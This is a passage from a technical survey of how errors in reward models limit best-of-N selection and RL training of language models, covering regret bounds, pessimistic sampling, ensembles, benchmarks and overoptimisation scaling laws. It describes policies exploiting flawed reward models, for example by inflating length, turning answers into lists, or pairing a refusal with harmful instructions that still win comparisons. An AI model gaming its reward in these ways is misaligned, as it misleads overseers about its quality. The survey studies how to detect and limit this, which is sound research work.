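Huang and colleagues prove that the comparator's coverage limits every algorithm, however much computing power it has. Take any coverage level $C^*$ from 16 up to the largest that the base policy allows. For any algorithm, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$, and a comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most $C^*$, such that the algorithm's regret on the prompt is at least

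$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, this comes to 0.025 for a coverage level of 100 and 0.25 for a level of 10,000.

Suppose the base policy writes 10,000 kinds of answer equally often, and the reward model scores them all 0. One kind is worth 1 and the rest 0, so the root-mean-square error is again 0.01. A comparator that always gives the good kind earns 1 per round, but the learner can only guess because the scores are identical, so it earns about 0.0001.

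The lower bound shows that some reward models with a given error cause this much regret, though others may cause less. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret matches this bound up to a constant factor. They caution that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's error, in which case their upper bounds overstate the regret that many real models cause.

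### Counting wrong comparisons instead

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which shares Block as an author with the earlier paper, argues against squared error because it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the outputs that best-of-$N$ returns. Reward models also learn from comparisons, and if nobody ever observes a numerical reward, it is unclear whether there is a true number for the scores to match. Sriraman and Block therefore measure pairwise disagreement, and judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its output beats a fresh output from the base policy, with ties counting half.

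Pairwise disagreement $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ has its own change-of-distribution inequality. For any cap $M\ge1$, the win rate computed from the scores differs from the true win rate by at most

$$M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[\max(w-M,\,0)\big].$$

The proof splits each weight $w$ into the part up to $M$ and the excess. The first part can multiply the disagreement by at most $M$, and in the second each comparison can be wrong by at most 1. Best-of-$N$ makes an output at most $N$ times as likely, so the excess is zero when $M=N$. According to the model's scores, the winner of 10 candidates beats a fresh output 91 per cent of the time. If the model ranks 1 per cent of pairs wrongly, this figure can be off by at most 10 percentage points, so the true rate is at least 81 per cent. With 100 candidates the possible error reaches 100 percentage points, and the inequality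 no longer guarantees anything.

Either measure can be small while the other is large. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model ranks every output correctly but gives them all scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Pairwise disagreement is zero, while the root-mean-square error is about 0.29. For the opposite case, adapted from one of Sriraman and Block's proofs, suppose a tenth of the answers are worth 1, the rest are worth between 0 and 0.005, and every score is 0.01 too high or too low at random. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but the model gets about 20 per cent of comparisons wrong. Nearly all of those are between answers that are almost equally bad, so choosing the wrong one loses very little reward.

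Pairwise disagreement can also be small when the reward model's mistakes cause large losses. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the loss in expected reward can be arbitrarily large while the disagreement goes to zero. Something similar can happen at the support desk. Suppose 1 per cent of answers always solve the problem, another 1 per cent solve it one time in a hundred, and the rest never do. The reward model scores the first two kinds at 0.5 and the rest at 0. Disagreement is just 0.0001, but a learner that picks at random among the top-scoring answers solves about half as many problems as a comparator that gives only the answers that always work. Their win rates are almost the same, at 99.0 per cent for the learner and 99.5 per cent for the comparator. The squared error does reflect the loss. Its root is 0.07, and with the comparator's coverage coefficient of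 100 the inequality allows for an error of 0.7.

When every answer's true reward is 0 or 1, the conflict disappears because expected reward and win rate rise and fall together. Otherwise, the choice of error measure depends on the goal. A help desk that counts solved problems needs squared error, even though it is harder to measure. Pairwise disagreement makes more sense for creative writing, where we can observe only which of two texts readers prefer.

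### Accurate scores that teach slowly

The reward model that squeezes all its scores between 0.50 and 0.51 would be perfect for best-of-$N$, which uses only the order of the scores. But it would be a poor choice for policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In this training, the language model writes several outputs for a prompt, and each step raises the probability of those that score above average. The further above average an output scores, the more its probability rises. When all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, the steps are tiny.

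In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the outputs that the policy writes for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both the true reward and the scores. In the regret identity, this slowdown counts as surrogate regret, because the learner fails to raise even the scores.

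For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each output, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The inaccurate model only has to score one good output much higher than all the others.

To test the theory, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, against several reward models, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between outputs of the initial policy and comparisons between answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Another was the gold reward, altered to keep the outputs in the same order but bring their scores closer together. Multiplying all scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so they first put all the models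 on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of models, including the squeezed gold reward, which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence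 about accuracy in general. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, because with the inaccurate models the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

High variance alone did not help either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained.

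Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some scoring errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer is rare and worth 1, a common answer is worth 0.8, and all others are worth −1. Policy-gradient training on these true rewards first makes the 0.8 answer dominant, and may then take a very long time to move away from it. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer at −1, training goes straight to the best one.

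Errors on improbable outputs provably have little effect on policy-gradient training for a while, because an output's influence on each step is proportional to its probability. How improbable the outputs must be depends on the length of training, and the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. A group of overrated outputs with a base probability of 0.0001 might therefore do little harm in a short training run, though it would ruin best-of-10,000.

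### Accuracy on unfamiliar outputs

The table above includes a test of extrapolation. The reward model that Razin and colleagues trained on dataset answers was right on 76.2 per cent of comparisons between such answers, but on only 58.7 per cent of comparisons between outputs of the policy it was supposed to train, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The benchmark-style figure therefore overstated the model's accuracy on the policy's outputs by 17.5 percentage points before optimisation began.

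How much a reward model's accuracy falls on answers unlike those in training depends on how it computes its scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares the usual design, which puts a scoring layer on top of a language model, with an implicit reward model, which derives the score from the probability that the language model gives to the answer. Both got about 97 per cent of comparisons right on mathematics answers like those in training. On mathematics answers with different wording, the usual design got 98.8 per cent right and the implicit one 51.5 per cent, barely better than chance. When the subject changed instead, the implicit models did as well as the others or better.

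Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested transfer between preference datasets. They trained a small reward model on human labels from one dataset, used it to label further examples, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. They tested both models, without retraining, on other datasets about the same quality (helpfulness or harmlessness). One larger model beat the small model by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset and by 0.52 on another. A different training method also gave a clear gain on the original dataset, but left the larger model 0.39 points below the small one elsewhere.

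Their remedy penalises the larger model when its internal representations drift from their pretrained state. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it didn't always prevent the larger model from doing worse than the smaller one. When trained with it on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness comparisons, the larger model scored 0.33 points above the smaller one on that dataset and 4.69 above it on UltraFeedback, but 2.61 below it on Anthropic's helpfulness data. These differences don't show how far the accuracy of either model fell. The datasets also come from different labellers with different instructions, so some of the apparent error may be disagreement about what a good answer is.

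### How well benchmark scores predict results

Developers usually choose a public reward model by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the one good answer out of four. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but the drop doesn't measure extrapolation alone, because random guessing gets 25 per cent on most of the new tasks and 50 per cent on the old ones.

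The benchmark's scores predicted well how 113 reward models would perform when choosing among 16 candidate answers on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They predicted much less well the results of PPO training with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests, and DPO, without a reward model, raised that to 60.3. PPO reached about the same average with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

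Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, which had started from a different language model than they had. Results also dropped sharply when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

Other studies compare benchmarks in the same way. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train one policy and checked the outcome against M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, and CARE, its own benchmark of cultural awareness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models and measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward.

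| Test of the reward model | Reward models | Optimisation | Agreement with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | correlation 0.87 |
| M-RewardBench | 17 | Policy gradient | $r^2$ below 0.1 |
| CARE | 17 | Policy gradient | $r^2$ above 0.6 |
| Personalized RewardBench | apparently 6 | Best-of-$N$ | rank correlation 0.26 |
| Personalized RewardBench | apparently 6 | PPO | rank correlation 0.37 |
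| Accuracy on training prompts | 13 | Policy gradient | rank correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |

An $r^2$ of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, and an $r^2$ of 0.1 to about 0.32. With so few models, the rank correlations for *Personalized RewardBench* are too imprecise to mean much, though two rival benchmarks did worse, at 0.03 to 0.14. The low figures in the last row are more informative. The accuracy test there used the same prompts and the same gold reward as the training, so a mismatch between benchmark and task cannot explain them.

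Shang and colleagues tried to improve the measure by ignoring a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training will not promote those answers. This usually predicted the results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to comparisons between probable outputs did not consistently help.

Checking the reasons behind a reward model's choices may be more useful than checking the choices alone. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before they choose an answer. The share of correct choices only weakly predicted the results of training, but a score that also considers whether the explanation is sound had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on HelpSteer3.

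For policy-gradient training, Malik and colleagues recommend that developers reuse the training recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model in their own set-up, rather than use the model itself. They advise starting the reward model from the same family of language models as the policy, because much depends on the match between the two.

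## Deciding how hard to optimise against the reward model

A support desk that uses best-of-$N$ must choose how many candidates to draw. A larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain a badly overrated one that beats it. Gao and colleagues found that true reward can rise at first and then fall while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Developers can try to stop near the peak, or use a method that limits the loss however many candidates they draw.

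### How many candidates to draw

For a single prompt, let $\varepsilon$ again be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs, and let $C$ be the comparator's average coverage coefficient. With rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-$N$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that $N$ is at least of order $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

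The fraction covers batches that contain nothing as good as the comparator's output. Its derivation uses a rule that picks from the batch to imitate the comparator. The rule can imitate outputs that the comparator makes at most $M$ times as likely as the base policy does. By Markov's inequality, the comparator's other outputs have a total probability of at most $C/M$. With $N$ candidates, the rule finds none to pick with probability about $e^{-N/M}$. Setting $M=N/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ lowers that probability to $\varepsilon$ and turns $C/M$ into the fraction in the bound. Best-of-$N$ scores at least as high as this rule because it takes the top-scoring candidate from the same batch.

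The square-root term bounds the reward model's average error on the response that best-of-$N$ selects. Best-of-$N$ has a coverage coefficient of at most $N$, so this error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

With all constants set to 1, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound comes to the following.

| Candidates $N$ | Missing good outputs | Reward-model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
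| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest near 440 candidates, at about 0.31. By 10,000 candidates, the total is uninformative because regret on one prompt cannot exceed 1. The best rate any algorithm can achieve, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, is about 0.03 here.

Best-of-$N$ can lose this much. Suppose nearly all answers are worth 0.70 and score 0.70, but one in 440 is worth 0.50 and scores 0.71. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then 0.01. A batch of 440 contains at least one bad answer 63 per cent of the time, and best-of-440 picks one whenever it does, so it loses 0.13 on average. A single random draw would lose almost nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that for every $N$ there is some problem on which best-of-$N$ has regret of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic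 factors, even though the comparator stays close to the base policy.

Tuning $N$ does not fully solve this. At the best $N$, the bound shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best achievable rate shrinks like $\varepsilon$. If developers cut the reward model's error to a thousandth, the bound for tuned best-of-$N$ falls only to about a hundredth. Huang and colleagues show that a tighter analysis could not improve this rate, because whatever $N$ developers choose, some problem has regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With few candidates, the batch contains too little information for any algorithm to match the comparator, and with many, best-of-$N$ selects outputs that the reward model overrates.

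Best-of-$N$ does much better if the uniform coverage coefficient $C_\infty$, the comparator's largest probability ratio, is small. The fraction in the bound then becomes $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, which falls fast, so a small batch is enough. With $C_\infty=10$ and the same error, the bound reaches about 0.08 near 50 candidates. Tasks with right and wrong answers fit this case. If a tenth of the base policy's answers are right and the comparator returns only those, in the same proportions, each is ten times as likely under the comparator, so both coefficients are 10. For long texts with many degrees of quality, the uniform coefficient can be exponentially larger than the average one.

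Nobody knows $C$ and $\varepsilon$ for each prompt, so in practice developers have to find a good $N$ by measurement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use a formula that gives the whole curve from one labelled batch. Sort the $N$ outputs from lowest to highest score, and let $r_{(i)}$ be the true reward of the $i$-th. For any $n$ up to $N$, an unbiased estimate of the true reward from best-of-$n$ is

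$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,r_{(i)}.$$

The best-of-$n$ estimate weights each output's true reward by the share of all possible groups of $n$ outputs in which that output has the top score. Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest score to highest, have true rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so only the third solves the problem. The estimate is 0.25 for one candidate, 0.33 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four. Averaging these estimates over many prompts shows roughly which $n$ gives the highest true reward. Most of the labelling can go to high-scoring outputs, because in an estimate of best-of-100 from 1,000 outputs, the top 50 carry more than 99 per cent of the weight.

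### A limit that does not depend on the batch size

In best-of-$N$, a single number controls both how widely the learner searches and how far it can move from the base policy. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[s]-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(C^{\pi}-1\big),$$

where $s$ is the score, $C^\pi$ is the policy's own coverage coefficient and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Theorists call this a chi-squared penalty. It suits the problem because $C^\pi$ is also the number that determines how large the reward model's average error can be under $\pi$.

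The best policy for this objective gives each output its base probability multiplied by a weight of $\max\{0,(s-\lambda)/\beta\}$. The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and also acts as a cut-off, because outputs that score below it get no weight. The algorithm samples from this policy approximately:

1. It draws $N$ candidates from the base policy and scores them.
2. It finds the $\lambda$ for which the candidates' weights average 1. After sorting the scores, this takes one pass through them.
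3. It goes through up to $N$ fresh candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by $(1-\lambda)/\beta$, the largest weight possible.
4. It returns the first candidate it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random draw.

Suppose five candidates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the weights are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The largest possible weight is 4, so the algorithm accepts an answer that scores 0.9 with probability 0.75 and one that scores 0.8 with probability 0.5. If $\beta$ were 0.01, only the top answer would have any weight, as in best-of-five. If $\beta$ were 0.5, even the answer that scores 0.2 would have a small chance of being accepted.

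A short argument gives the regret bound for the exact policy. Since $\pi$ maximises the penalised score, the comparator's expected score can exceed its own by at most $\frac{\beta}{2}(C-C^\pi)$. Adding the reward model's errors on both policies gives

$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\beta}{2}\big(C-C^\pi\big).$$

As the policy moves away from the base policy, the possible error grows with the square root of $C^\pi$, but the penalty grows with $C^\pi$ itself. The error minus the penalty can therefore never exceed $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, which leaves

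$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The best setting, $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, gives a bound of $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is about 0.06 in the example and matches the best achievable rate up to a constant. If $\beta$ is ten times too large or too small, the bound rises to 0.19.

Huang and colleagues prove that approximate sampling changes this bound only by a constant factor once $N$ is of order $\frac1\beta\ln\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}$, or roughly 3,300 candidates here. Beyond that, the bound does not depend on $N$. The algorithm's target policy depends on $\beta$ but not on $N$, and with $\beta=0.1$ it makes no output more than 11 times as likely as the base policy does. Extra candidates only bring the sampling closer to that target. Performance can still decline as $N$ grows if it starts above the guarantee, but it cannot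 fall below it.

The method needs more than the 440 candidates that worked best for best-of-$N$. Some extra sampling is unavoidable, because with fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ candidates, every algorithm has regret of order $1/N$ on some problem. The ideal $\beta$ also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, so developers still have to tune it.

### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-$N$ with InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems and college-level multiple-choice questions. They generated about 20,000 answers per question with each of several small open language models and repeatedly drew batches from these answers. On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest of their four reward models, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising.

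The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single random answer from the base policy, with at most 8,192 candidates. The standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 for Mistral-7B.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-$N$ | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-$N$ | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −12.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
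| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| ArmoRM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 63.7 | 53.2 |

Pessimism helped most where the reward model was poor. Across all the language models and tasks, it had the higher average in 20 of 22 comparisons using the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 using the two larger ones. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. With ArmoRM and Mistral-7B, pessimism lowered the gain by about ten points. On a sample question answered by another language model, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer, so best-of-$N$ would always pick a right answer with enough candidates.

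The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but fixed $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-$N$. They report that the two methods do about equally well when $N$ is well chosen. They attribute this to all the answers being either right or wrong, since the average and uniform coverage coefficients then coincide and best-of-$N$ is already close to optimal. A smaller test on open-ended instructions, with 128 questions and five repetitions, was too noisy to separate the methods. The experiments therefore support the claim that pessimism prevents the decline, but give little evidence that it beats best-of-$N$ at its peak.

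### When the goal is to win comparisons

Sriraman and Block, who use win rate and pairwise disagreement $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ instead of expected reward and squared error, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-$N$. If $w$ is the ratio between the comparator's probability for an output and the base policy's, the win-rate regret of best-of-$N$ is at most a constant times

$$N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\ln\frac1{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}+\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[\max(w-M,0)\big],\qquad M=\frac{N}{\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}.$$

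The expectation is the share of the comparator's probability that exceeds $M$ times the base policy's. For any algorithm, there is also a problem on which its regret is provably at least of order $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ plus this excess, with $M$ chosen to minimise the sum. Best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The possible error now grows in proportion to $N$, so drawing too many candidates can still do harm. Sriraman and Block prevent this by drawing $N$ candidates and returning a random one from the top-scoring $N/M$. With $M=10$, the desk picks from the top 100 of 1,000 candidates, or from the top 1,000 of 10,000. According to the scores, the chosen answer beats a fresh output about 95 per cent of the time. Selection makes no output more than about ten times as likely as it was before selection, so if the reward model ranks 1 per cent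 of pairs wrongly, the true win rate is at least about 85 per cent, however large the batch.

This rule is easier to run than InferenceTimePessimism because it needs no normalising constant or rejection sampling. Developers still have to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-$N$ to remain the usual choice where the decline is not a concern. They also show that InferenceTimePessimism can do badly on win rate. For any factor, however large, they construct a problem where its regret with the best $\beta$ is that many times the regret of the top-fraction rule with the best $M$.

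The two papers' theorems are compatible, but the papers disagree about whether the goal should be expected reward or win rate. The lower bounds for expected reward rely on outputs that are rare under the base policy and much better than the rest. A learner that misses these outputs has a much lower expected reward but only a slightly lower win rate. When answers are either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and both papers find that tuned best-of-$N$ is close to optimal.

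A high win rate can also hide bad outputs. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a reply that opens with a refusal and then provides harmful instructions. It may win against a reply that provides the instructions immediately, but it is still unacceptable.

### The same choice in training

Developers who train a policy against the reward model usually limit optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's. The ideal policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the output's score and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. Errors in the scores therefore have an exponential effect. Overrating an output by 0.2 multiplies its weight by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about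 55 when $\beta$ is 0.05.

The chi-squared penalty is safer in this respect because its weights grow only linearly with the score. At $\beta=0.1$, an output can become about 22,000 times as likely under a KL penalty, but only 11 times as likely under the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues point out that for some problems no setting of the KL penalty achieves the regret bound of InferenceTimePessimism.

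Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the result of a KL penalty before any training. Developers collect outputs from the base policy, obtain their true rewards, and average these rewards, weighting each by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the reward model's score for that output. The average estimates the true reward of the ideal policy, and repeating the calculation for several values of $\beta$ shows where stronger optimisation starts to lower the true reward. When the researchers estimated gains in the reward model's own scores, fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt were usually enough. Small values of $\beta$ required more, because a few high-scoring outputs then carry most of the weight.

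A real training run may not reach the ideal policy. In tests on summarisation and safety, PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) all gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same KL divergence. Best-of-$N$ came close to the maximum at every divergence tested, although the largest divergences required almost 10,000 candidates per prompt. These results measure only the reward model's scores, so they don't show whether higher-scoring responses are actually better.

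### Using several reward models

Limits on $N$, $M$ or $\beta$ restrain optimisation towards every high-scoring output, whether or not its score is accurate. An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same outputs, may help identify the overrated ones. If the models' errors differ, an overrated output will often get a very high score from one model and ordinary scores from the rest.

Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores: take their mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from their mean. Suppose five models score two answers as follows.

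| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The mean favours B because of a single enthusiastic model. Both cautious rules favour A.

Such rules only make sense if the models share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not give them. The lowest of five scores means little if one model scores everything 2 points lower. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. It also subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance, so doubling all the scores does not change which answer wins.

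The first results were very encouraging. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In one version they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human labellers often disagree on about that share. With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, neither cautious rule overoptimised. The final gold reward was up to about 30 per cent higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. The plain mean did overoptimise with noisy labels.

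In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced the decline but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward. Using five reward models instead of four brought little improvement.

Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by using one network with three output layers, each of which gives its own score. PPO reached about the same gold reward with this model as with three full reward models.

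Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds, giving 25 per task and model size. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to make the same mistakes.

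Ensembles helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as judge, best-of-$N$ with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and an ensemble whose members came from different runs raised it to 90 per cent. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, by contrast, it was a cautious rule that prevented the decline.

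Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent every failure. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent of those in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. In each case every ensemble member rewarded the same pattern, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

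Adding more models to an ensemble cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose every reward model overrates lists by 0.2 and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging five models cuts the independent part to about 0.045, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.01, but the 0.2 remains. The variance between the models measures only the independent part. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation moves the policy towards outputs far from that data.

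Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since turned this into a theorem. They consider a policy trained with a KL penalty on the mean score of $n$ reward models, drawn independently from the same training process. As $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches the level it would reach if trained on the average score over all possible training runs, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. In the limit, the policy does as well as one trained on the true reward if that average score is correct, but it optimises the biased score if the average is biased.

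The rate omits a constant whose worst-case value, by the paper's estimate, is about 5 billion for scores between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty of 0.1, so developers cannot use the theorem to work out how many reward models they need. The paper contains no new experiments on ensembles.

Comparisons do not record how much better one answer is than the other, so every member of an ensemble of reward models can fit them perfectly and still have very large errors in its scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose addressing this earlier, during data collection, by also recording the size of each preference.

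## Deciding how many true labels to collect, and when

Besides limiting optimisation, developers can collect more true labels and train a better reward model, which lets them optimise harder before true reward starts to fall. Labels are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to buy and whether to buy them all before training starts.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues studied how true reward changes under optimisation. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

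Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-$N$ the divergence is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, so $d$ is about 2.4 for 1,000 candidates. The gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how fast the reward model's errors overtake them. For best-of-$N$, the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

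Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and $\beta$ changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak from the reward model's number of parameters. The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the number of labels had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but they found no simple formula for the improvement. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same labels did not.

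Methods that train directly on comparisons show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, and used GPT-4 as the judge. When the KL limit was loose, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the labels and then got worse.

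### A ceiling set by the labels

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the number of labels to the largest possible gain in true reward over the base policy. That gain is of order $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$, from here on, is the limit on KL divergence.

They derive this from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Labellers compare $M$ pairs, which the developers choose without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The base policy picks a relevant response without regard to its reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The gain $\Delta$ of any policy based on the labels then satisfies

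$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain once by the divergence and once by the labels. For the divergence, it uses a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity $f$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[f]\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

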